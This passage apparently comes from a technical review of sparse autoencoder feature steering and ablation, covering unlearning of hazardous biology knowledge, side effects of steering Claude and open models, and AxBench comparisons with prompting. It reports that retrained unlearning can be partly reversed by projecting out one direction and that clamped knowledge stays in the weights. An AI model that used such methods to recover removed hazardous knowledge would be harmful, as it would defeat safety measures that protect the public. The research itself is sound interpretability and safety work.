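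The feature for exposure activates on that word in any context, including photography, and the negative coefficient suppressed the photographic sense too. This fits the feature's activations but not its label. The chemistry example is harder to interpret, because the unsteered answer never used the word "exposure". The steered answer dropped the advice about protective glasses, perhaps because the feature does have something to do with hazards, or because the text happened to develop differently. The steered photography answer also states that both faster and slower shutter speeds make a picture blurry. The intervention may not have caused this mistake, because the unsteered answer already had the physics backwards, stating that a faster shutter gives a brighter image.

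In the funeral example, the model used "casket" instead of "coffin". The two words mean the same thing in this sentence, so the model evidently still had the concept of a burial container. This supports Ronge and colleagues' view that the feature represents the letters "coff" rather than coffee. It also shows why the disappearance of a word is poor evidence that a model has lost the concept.

### Removing biology knowledge

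Unlearning is a more demanding use of ablation that aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Google chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They tested the models with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark for unlearning methods.

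Gemma 2B answered 44% of these questions correctly, but with four options, guessing would give 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues asked the model each question with its options in all 24 possible orders. They kept only the questions that the model always got right, which left 172 for Gemma 2B. A model that always answers "A" would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders, so this filter also removes questions that a model gets right only because it prefers one letter.

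They began with a layer 9 feature in Gemma 2B that responds to natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Their test question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, option A, mentions selective pressure. They then clamped the feature to lower and lower values wherever it was active.

| Clamped value | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 |
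| 0 to −5 | Almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely, C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 |

Zeroing the feature had no noticeable effect, while clamping it to about −20 reversed the answer. The model's predictions on ordinary web text barely got worse over this range, and its scores on unrelated questions did not fall until the value passed −30.

How extreme a clamp to −20 is depends on the text used to measure the feature's maximum activation. The maximum was 10.88 on the biology questions but only 2.6 on an equally large sample of web text, so the same clamp is −1.8 times the maximum by the first measure and −7.7 times by the second.

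After the intervention, the model became almost certain of a wrong answer. This does not look like ignorance, because a model that no longer knew the answer should spread its probability over the four options. Farrell and colleagues also note that the intervention might destroy information, leaving the model to guess, or replace it with something false. Across the 24 orderings of the options, the model got 19 wrong and 5 right, which is within the 6 correct answers they would accept from a model that had fully unlearned the fact. For other questions and features, the number of orderings that became wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

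Alternatively, the clamp may have made the model less likely to choose option A by disrupting how it processed that option's text, while leaving its knowledge of bats and resistance intact. The feature was active mainly on the words of option A, so the conditional clamp made most of its changes there. Asking the question without any options would help to rule out this explanation.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that negative values are necessary and that zeroing is ineffective. They cite only the experiment with this one feature, which isn't enough to show that zeroing never works. Arditi and Chen reduced misalignment by zeroing ten features at once, which perhaps worked because removing ten together leaves fewer substitutes.

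### Comparison with retraining

To remove more than one fact, Farrell and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3. They discarded features that were active too often on Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of tokens. From the rest, they picked the 10, 20 or 50 that were active most often on texts about bioweapons. They clamped each one to a fixed negative value wherever it was active. Multiplying the activations by a negative number worked about as well but had more side effects, especially with several features.

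The comparison method was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains the weights of three layers so that hazardous text produces distorted activations while ordinary text keeps its usual ones. Both methods could lower the biology score to similar levels. Clamping features did more damage than RMU on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and aging, but less to the model's predictions on web text.

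The web text result may understate the damage from the conditional clamp. Farrell and colleagues chose features that are seldom active on general text, so the clamp leaves most of that text alone, and averaging over 50,000 tokens hides any damage in the few passages where it acts. The unrelated questions are a better test of whether the model stays useful, and retraining did better on them. Clamping ten features caused less damage on web text than clamping 20 or 50, so adding features did not bring clamping closer to retraining.

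RMU may not remove knowledge either. After retraining, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues also cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the lost knowledge by projecting a single direction out of all the retrained model's intermediate activations. Applying the projection throughout the model matters because, if it is applied at only one layer, later layers can write the same direction back.

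This finding suggested that in Farrell and colleagues' own experiments, the encoder might only be detecting biology questions, while the negative clamp disrupted the model by adding a large vector. If so, any large vector would have the same effect, whatever its direction. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the biology features as triggers but clamped a random feature to a large negative value whenever a biology feature was active.

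In Gemma 2 2B, random directions removed much less knowledge than the biology directions and did more damage to web text, so the biology directions mattered, but in Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The bat question result came from Gemma 2B, so it is uncertain whether the direction of the natural selection feature had much to do with the changed answer. In a separate check on that question, Farrell and colleagues clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the prompt. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but had large side effects. Only biology features changed it without large side effects. This is some evidence that the choice of feature matters, but the check varied both the trigger and the direction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

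Even where clamping works, it changes only the activations. The knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp. Farrell and colleagues suggest the method might still help when users can reach a model only through a company's servers, but they think it needs a large improvement in either the dictionaries or the intervention before it can succeed.

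*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends the conditional clamp, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the dictionary to guide changes to the model's representations. Proposals from 2026 include *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* and *Neuralyzing the Trace*, which uses "contrastive" SAEs.

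### What a successful rerun must show

An ablation rerun should start from an ability that the model reliably has and show that the model loses it. In multiple-choice tests, the 24 orderings are a good way to establish the ability. To establish the loss, the experimenter should test the same knowledge in other ways, such as with an open question, a paraphrase or another language. For example, a model that outputs "casket" would fail a search for the word "coffin" but correctly answer a question about what people bury the dead in.

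The rerun also needs control features, chosen at random from those that are active on the same tokens as the target feature and have a similar value of $f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$, so that zeroing them moves the vector about as far. A feature drawn at random from the whole dictionary would almost certainly be inactive, and zeroing it would do nothing. By chance alone, the target feature's effect would be larger than those of 99 matched features about one time in a hundred.

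The trigger and the direction of a negative clamp can each cause its effect, so a control must do more than match the size of the displacement. Farrell and colleagues separate the two by keeping the original trigger and replacing the direction with a random one. The experimenter should try many random directions of the same length as the original, since any one of them may happen to be unusually harmless or disruptive.

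If zeroing one feature has no effect, the next step is to zero it together with its near-duplicates, using matched groups of the same size as controls. Candidates include features with similar directions or high attribution on the prompt. An effect that appears only for the whole group would suggest that the model uses the concept but stores it redundantly. If only clamping below zero has an effect, the rerun shows that negative clamping can suppress the ability, but not whether the model was using the feature.

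## Off-target changes and loss of coherence

Removing a feature can damage more than the ability under test. For example, when Farrell and colleagues clamped biology features, scores in unrelated subjects also fell. Amplifying a feature carries the same risk. Off-target effects and loss of coherence need different tests. Off-target effects are changes in behavior that the feature's label does not predict, and they can occur in fluent text. Text loses coherence when it becomes repetitive, ungrammatical or fails to answer the question, even if it is full of the target concept.

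### Anthropic's 29 features

In its October 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic looked for side effects of 29 features from its largest dictionary. Most had labels related to social bias or political ideology, though the list also includes features for agreement and for Asian food. The team steered with one feature at a time, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary. They gave the steered model four kinds of multiple-choice questions:

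- **MMLU** tests knowledge of many academic subjects.
- **PubMedQA** tests knowledge of biomedical research.
- **BBQ** describes situations involving people from different social groups and measures how far the answers follow stereotypes. It covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability.
- **Political questions** ask the model to choose between stances on abortion or immigration.

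The most precise way to score such questions is to read the probability of each option directly from the model. Anthropic's team instead sampled 10 answers to each question, which took less engineering work. For a single question, the share of answers that pick a given option can then have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. These errors partly cancel over many questions, but Anthropic's curves still fluctuated, especially around a steering strength of 0.

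Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. To the team's surprise, this "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features. It was also mostly the same on PubMedQA. Its edges are approximate. If the nine strengths tested from −20 to 20 were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, so accuracy could start to fall anywhere between 5 and 10.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of how the model writes. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". The prompt is to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At a steering strength of 0, the model offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one ending with "she" and then explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it dropped the nurse and rambled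 about the lack of men in elementary teaching. That answer is mostly grammatical and doesn't repeat itself, so an automatic check for loops would pass it even though it doesn't do what the user asked.

### Changes that the labels did not predict

Anthropic then measured bias and political answers at steering strengths from −5 to 5. The table shows how some of the results changed between the lowest strength and the highest.

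| Feature label | What changed | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9%, direction not stated |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
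| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24% |

For the political answers, these figures are percentage points. The left-wing feature reduced the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost zero, which Anthropic calls a decrease "by 25%", although the relative decrease was close to 100%.

The units of the bias scores are less certain. Durmus plots the scores on a scale from 0% to 40% but gives no starting values in the text. A 13% increase in age bias could therefore mean 13 percentage points or a relative increase, such as from 30% to about 34%. Percentage points seem more likely, because Anthropic uses the same wording for both kinds of test.

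Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias had two unexpected effects. It made the model's answers more biased, and it affected age bias more than gender bias. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have emphasized gender so heavily that its answers counted as biased on the test. No one could have told from the feature's label whether turning it up would increase or decrease bias. The feature does not necessarily activate in contexts about age, so reading the passages that activate it most would not have revealed the effect on age bias. An auditor who tested only for gender bias would have missed the larger change.

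The anti-abortion feature moved immigration answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. Anthropic describes this in a caption as the largest effect of any feature on immigration answers, but reports larger changes for three other features in the text. Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. This is plausible, since the two stances often occur together in American politics, and the left-wing feature moved answers on both topics the other way. The anti-abortion feature may partly represent social conservatism, which would make its label too narrow.

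Random answering could explain some of the same numbers. With the political neutrality feature, anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality, but a model that picks at random between two options would also give 50%. If anti-immigration answers normally made up about 25% of the total, as they did at the start of the left-wing feature's sweep, an increase of 22 or 24 points would also take them close to 50%. The steered model may have become less decisive rather than more opposed to immigration. Its MMLU accuracy held up, so it wasn't guessing at everything, but it could have been guessing on matters of opinion. A rerun could swap the order of the two options and check whether the model still chooses the same stance.

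In Anthropic's most encouraging result, turning up either of two features, labeled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the steering factor for the multiple perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%.

The neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, whereas the multiple perspectives feature did not. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "can't tell", while others do. A model that says "can't tell" more often will look less biased, but it will get more of the answerable questions wrong. If the neutrality feature has this effect, that would explain its results. Separate accuracy figures for the two kinds of question would show whether it does.

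### Flat accuracy and weak features

Stable accuracy at steering strengths between −5 and 5 is reassuring only if the feature has a real effect at those strengths, because a feature that does almost nothing will not hurt accuracy. At some strengths in Louapre's Eiffel Tower sweep, the answers stayed good but never mentioned the tower.

Anthropic's immigration feature may be another case. Steering it changed answers on its own topic by 3.9 points, which could be partly noise. With 100 questions and 10 samples each, the difference between two strengths would have a standard error of up to 2.2 points from sampling alone. The feature's flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that steering is harmless.

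The anti-abortion feature is much better evidence. It moved answers on its own topic by 50 points at strengths where MMLU accuracy held, so at least some steering of Claude was evidently effective without reducing that accuracy. The study does not establish how many of the 29 features behave like this one and how many are weak. Plotting each feature's target effect against its loss of accuracy would answer this better than plotting accuracy against strength, and would avoid the problem of units.

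Anthropic acknowledges that it studied only 29 features out of millions, that it used few evaluations, and that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of what a model does. It suggests having people compare steered models in more varied situations. It concludes that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone deploying a steered model would need to evaluate it carefully first.

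### Detecting broken text

Reruns on open models can produce thousands of answers, too many to read, so researchers often use simple programs to check for signs of breakdown. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that such programs can miss badly damaged text.

Their features relate to how a model answers personal questions, such as what fascinates it. For Qwen, they used three features, labeled as philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. They steered additively at every token, with either one feature or the sum of all three. Their prompts were three personal questions and three control tasks: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a flat tire. They call the full set of combinations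 of features and strengths a "steering grid". A typical steering test covers only one of these combinations.

With all three Qwen features at +500, 32 of the 36 answers to control tasks (88.9%) contained at least one of the words "consciousness", "reality", "existence" and "philosophy", the same rate as for personal questions. Without steering, the rate was 2.8% for control tasks and 75% for personal questions, so most of the increase was off target.

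The philosophy feature alone put none of these words into the control answers at +500. Comparing that result with the combination's exaggerates the effect of combining features, because the sum of the three directions is about 1.9 times as long as one of them. At +1000, which moves the vector about as far as the combination does, the philosophy feature alone put the words into 56% of the control answers.

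At +500, the model was mostly recycling phrases, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's loop detector flagged none of the answers. It flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. They then measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words in an answer by the total number of words. This ratio had fallen to 35% of its value without steering. None of the 36 control answers met their standard for intact text, which requires a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence. The figure of 88.9% therefore shows that the target words spread to unrelated tasks, but not that the resulting text was readable.

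The Llama results were clearer evidence that widespread off-target effects can occur in fluent text. Steering with one feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities, at a strength of +10, inserted related words into 50% to 80% of the answers, depending on the control task. The vocabulary was slightly more varied than without steering, and 83% of the answers were intact.

Louapre's repetition score would probably have caught the repeated phrases in Qwen's answers, because it also counts repeats that are not adjacent. His surprise score might have rated those answers better than a coherent change of style, because recycled phrases are easier for the unsteered model to predict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that one Qwen feature's output, a list of single words separated by commas, was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text. When the disclaimer feature replaced Qwen's disclaimers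 with a contemplative voice, the text was 6.8 times as surprising, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A filter that removes surprising answers would keep the list of words and discard the change of voice. Louapre's search formula reduced this risk by combining surprise with repetition.

Vocabulary alone is also insufficient. With the three Qwen features at −1000, vocabulary was at 95% of normal, but the loop detector flagged 31% of the answers. A rerun should report both measures. It should also compare each steered answer with unsteered answers to the same prompt, since recipes and instructions naturally repeat more words than essays. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their threshold for intact text by inspecting examples and did not check it against human ratings.

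None of these measures detects an off-target effect when the text is still coherent. Turning down Gemma's disclaimer feature to −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as the feature's label predicts. It also raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 6% to 100%. One answer included "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". Vocabulary was at 98% of normal and the loop detector flagged nothing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the change because they wrote a test for the word "we". Anyone who reran the experiment and counted only disclaimers would have reported a moderate success with no side effects.

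### Why vector length does not predict breakdown

The size of the displacement does not determine when text will break, even when measured as a fraction of the activation vector's length. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared interventions that changed the vector's length and direction by similar amounts: the philosophy feature at −1000, all three features at −500, and 50 random directions at −1000. Each made the vector 1.5 to 1.6 times its original length, and the cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.64.

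The length ratio and the cosine are closely related. If the displacement is at right angles to the original vector and $r$ times as long, the vector's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, and its cosine with the original is 1 divided by that factor. A ratio of 1.57 gives a cosine of 0.64, which matches the measured value, and an $r$ of about 1.2. Matching both length and angle therefore matches the size of the displacement but does not fix its direction. The table shows the damage from interventions of similar size within each model. The figures for Qwen cover all six prompts, and those for Gemma and Llama cover the control tasks.

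| Model | Intervention | Answers flagged for loops | Vocabulary relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Philosophy feature, −1000 | 4.4% | 65% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Three features, −500 | 4.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Random directions, −1000 | 8.5% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Three features, +200 | 58.3% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random directions, +345 | 1.7% | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three features, −10 | 20.8% | 30% |
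| Llama 3.1 8B | One feature, −17.9 | 12.5% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random directions, −17.9 | 0% | 90% |

In Gemma and Llama, feature directions did far more damage than random directions of the same size. Qwen's totals are similar for all three interventions, but it usually still wrote a recognizable soup recipe with random directions, whereas with the three features turned down it sometimes kept the layout of a recipe and filled it with invented codes, under a title like "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". A search for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three features, 1 of 90 with the philosophy feature alone, and 6 of 2,400 with random directions, several of which were ordinary abbreviations in brackets.

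Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three Qwen features, chosen to have nearly the same combined length. None produced the codes, but they caused other kinds of damage. At the same strength and almost the same displacement, the share of answers with loops ranged from 8% to 54%, and vocabulary ranged from 30% to 117% of normal.

Length has such limited predictive power because it determines only how strongly the original content reaches the later layers (about 64% of normal at $r = 1.2$). What the displacement $v$ itself does depends on its direction. As in Anthropic's attribution estimate, a small displacement changes any quantity $q$ that the later layers compute, such as the logit of a word, by roughly

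$$\Delta q \approx v \cdot \nabla_x q$$

A displacement at right angles to the gradient has no effect on $q$, however important $q$ is for the answer. In Llama, where these vectors have 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it is usually almost at right angles to the gradient. A feature's direction comes from patterns in the model's activations, so the later layers are more likely to respond to it. The formula is inaccurate for a displacement as large as $r = 1.2$, but it shows why displacements of equal length can have different effects.

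Steering size still matters for any given direction. With the three Gemma features, loops appeared in none of the control answers at +100, in 58% at +200 and in all of them at +400.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain the codes by suggesting that each Qwen feature carries some of the content the model needs, so the model can work without one but not without all three. That may be right for Qwen, although the confidence intervals for the one-feature and three-feature rates overlap slightly. In Llama, however, turning down one feature did about as much damage as turning down three by the same total distance.

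Even the size of the displacement is easy to misjudge. They report an average vector length of 1,577 for Qwen, which would make $r$ only 0.63 at a strength of 1000, lower than the ratios they measured. They attribute the discrepancy to the shorter vectors of the answer tokens, but they measured these ratios on prompt tokens. A few exceptionally long vectors, perhaps at the beginning of the text, could be inflating the average. OpenAI's follow-up on persona features avoids this problem by using the median length.

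### Lost accuracy in open models

Two experiments on open models measured how steering affects standard tests, and both found larger losses than Anthropic reports within its sweet spot.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the three features in layer 22 of the chat version of Gemma 3 12B that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They added each feature's direction separately, at twice its maximum activation, and tested the model on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The model answered 37.9% of GPQA questions correctly without steering, and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three features in turn. On AIME, it scored 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the same three features.

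GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. Lost knowledge alone would not explain a score of 13.6%. The model may also have stopped giving usable answers, in which case a loss of coherence could be mistaken for a loss of reasoning. The share of answers that contain no valid choice would show how often this happened.

The smaller differences could be noise. The percentages are consistent with 198 GPQA questions and 30 AIME problems, which are common sizes for these tests. If those sizes are right, the drop from 26.7% to 20.0% on AIME is two problems, and the model answered nine fewer GPQA questions correctly for the feature that scored 33.3%. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, which is fair for that feature but not for the other two.

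Even large losses do not prove that the features were responsible for reasoning. Ma and colleagues spend most of their paper arguing that features chosen in this way respond to typical wording such as "Let's break down". Pushing a model toward such wording at every token could disrupt its answers, and so could a large push in an unrelated direction. The three features were also steered at the same multiple of their own maximum activations, so the pushes may have differed in size. The feature that did the least damage may have had a lower maximum or a shorter direction vector.

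In the second experiment, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer by clamping a feature linked to refusal in layer 6 (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*). They then measured how often the model refused harmless prompts and how well it did on MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The clamping strengths are raw activation values.

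| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

XSTest includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, so amplifying a refusal feature would be expected to cause some extra refusals. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the accuracy tests, so the model was attempting the mathematics and getting it wrong. Reconstruction error can't be the cause either, because they added the error back after clamping, as Anthropic does.

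They suggest that refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. The clamp may also have moved the vector far enough in an early layer to harm many tasks, whatever the feature represents. Clamping a matched random direction would help distinguish these explanations, since it should do much less harm than clamping the feature if entanglement is the cause. However, the results for Gemma and Llama above show that a feature direction can be unusually harmful for other reasons.

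O'Brien and colleagues found that the model's text usually began to change only above a clamp value of 10. They chose 10 as the best compromise, although it lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 points and its GSM8K score by 12. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 halved the GSM8K score. Unlike Anthropic's anti-abortion feature, this feature apparently had no setting that produced a strong target effect and kept accuracy intact.

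### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate feature in this way takes a lot of computation. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which features would cause side effects from statistics computed without steering. Duan used 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To get data for the predictions, Duan added each feature's direction once, at the last token of many short Wikipedia passages, and recorded two properties.

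**Stability** is how consistently the feature changes the model's next-token scores. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in all the logits on passage $i$ and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

A value of 1 means the feature pushes the logits along the same line every time. A second version of the score leaves out the absolute value, so pushes in opposite directions lower it.

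**Collateral** is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, averaged over the passages. Dividing collateral by the average size of the logit change gives collateral per unit of effect, so that features don't score low just because their effects are weak.

The predictors fall into four groups:

- the geometry of the dictionary, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its nearest neighbors
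- how often and how strongly the feature activates
- how many other features tend to be active at the same time
- how much the direction would change the logits if one skipped the remaining layers

The formula for small displacements implies that a direction that overlaps with many other features' directions should disturb more features, and that one that directly affects many logits should have a more diffuse effect.

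Duan tested a linear model with five-fold cross-validation across features, using all predictors except activation strength. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values. Stability is calculated without the absolute value, and collateral is the plain count.

| Model | Correlation for stability | Correlation for collateral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
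| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These predictions were clearly better than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature activates. But a rank correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ranking. That is enough to shorten a list of candidates, but not to rely on any one of them without testing it. In Gemma, the predictions failed for the absolute version of stability, with a correlation of 0.03.

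For each model, Duan then chose 25 to 32 features predicted to be clean and the same number predicted to be messy, and compared the two groups on new passages.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
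| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The features selected as clean did better on both collateral change and stability only in GPT-2, where the collateral result is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Llama, they caused 26% less collateral change but were no more stable. In Gemma, they caused only 4% less, and Duan warns that a small difference in effect size may account for some of that reduction.

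Even the clean features in Llama and Gemma had stability scores near 0.2, so the same steering intervention changed the logits quite differently across passages. The target effect may still have been consistent, because the logits cover the whole vocabulary, and a feature could reliably favor a few related words while its effects on thousands of others varied.

The best single predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was the crowding of similar directions, and in Gemma it was the length of the feature's encoder weights. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of collateral was the direct effect on the logits. When Duan replaced the Llama dictionary with one four times as large, the predictions remained useful, but selecting features now improved stability instead of collateral. Anyone screening a new dictionary would therefore have to steer with a few hundred of its features first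 to fit the predictions for the others.

A more serious limitation is that Duan's interventions are much weaker than the ones that cause visible damage. Each added the feature's direction once, at one token. In layer 16 of Llama, that is about 0.06 times the vector's length if the direction has length one, whereas most of the features that Ronge and colleagues steered needed at least 0.3. In GPT-2, just doubling the strength weakened the advantage in collateral. The experiment also generated no text, so it could not detect loops, wrong answers or a change in political stance. To test whether the predictions help with those, one could steer clean and messy features at the strength where each shows its target effect, and then compare how much each lowers the score on a test such as MMLU.

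## Comparison with prompting and simple steering vectors

Steering a feature may control a model less well than a sentence in the prompt, even if it has a strong target effect and few side effects. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, a one-line instruction scored 1.67 and the steered feature scored 0.44. A prompt also needs no dictionary or access to the weights. A rerun that compares the steered model only with the unsteered one can therefore show that an effect is real, but not that steering is a sensible way to produce it.

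Another kind of baseline replaces the SAE feature with a direction computed from a few dozen example texts. The experimenter adds this direction at the same layer in the same way, so the comparison tests whether the dictionary contributed anything. *AxBench*, from which Louapre took his grades, includes both kinds of baseline.

### How the rivals work

For the prompt baseline, GPT-4o mini receives the concept and writes an instruction telling the model under test to work it into every response. The experimenter puts this instruction before the user's request. Because GPT-4o mini is stronger than the model under test, this baseline is harder to beat than a single line typed by a user.

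A difference-in-means vector needs texts with the concept and texts without it. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, collects the activation vectors at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ contains the vectors from all tokens of the texts with the concept, and $H^-$ contains those from the other texts. This involves no training. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and what remains should mostly represent the concept.

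ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduces, also uses one vector $w$ at one layer, but learns it by training. The vector first acts as a detector, giving each token an activation $a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x_t)$. It then acts as a steering direction, scaled by the average of the $k$ largest activations in the text:

$$x_t' = x_t + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

Training adjusts $w$ so that the steered model assigns a higher probability to responses that contain the concept. It also penalizes activations outside the top $k$. The experimenter sets the strength by hand when steering new text.

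Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's weights instead of its activations. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha A B$$

If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers, while a rank-four $A$ and $B$ together hold only 16,000. Training $A$ and $B$ therefore takes fewer resources than training $W$, but the result is harder to interpret than a single direction. A related method, LoReFT, learns low-rank edits to the activations of the prompt's tokens in several layers.

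### The AxBench procedure

*AxBench* took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. It used 500 labels for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contain it and 72 that do not. All the supervised methods trained on these 144 texts. The SAE method did not need them because it used the feature whose label had supplied the concept.

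Difference-in-means is at a disadvantage because the two halves of the training data contain responses to different instructions. If one half happens to include more cooking questions, some of that difference ends up in the vector. Pairing two responses to the same instruction would reduce this problem.

To test a method on a concept, the experimenters drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval. The model answered each one at a fixed set of strengths, in up to 128 tokens at a temperature of 1.0. The experimenters used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to calculate the reported score. GPT-4o mini graded the answers on concept, instruction and fluency, and the experimenters combined the grades using the harmonic mean, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

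### The steering scores

The scores below are averages out of a maximum of 2.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
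| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored over five times as high as the SAE features. By the same reasoning as for the Eiffel Tower answers, at least 83% of the SAE answers and at least 11% of the prompted answers got a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency.

Only two of the single-vector methods beat the SAE features. ReFT-r1's average score was more than three times the SAE score, a lead of 0.378, and its win rate was 81.8% when *AxBench* compared the two concept by concept. Difference-in-means led by 0.074 on average, with a win rate of 58.7%. Most of that lead came from the earlier layer of each model, and at the later layers it was only 0.027 and 0.018.

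Other simple vectors did worse than the SAE features. The first principal component of the activations (their direction of greatest variation) averaged 0.105, and the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognize the concept averaged 0.098. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is therefore true of only some simple baselines.

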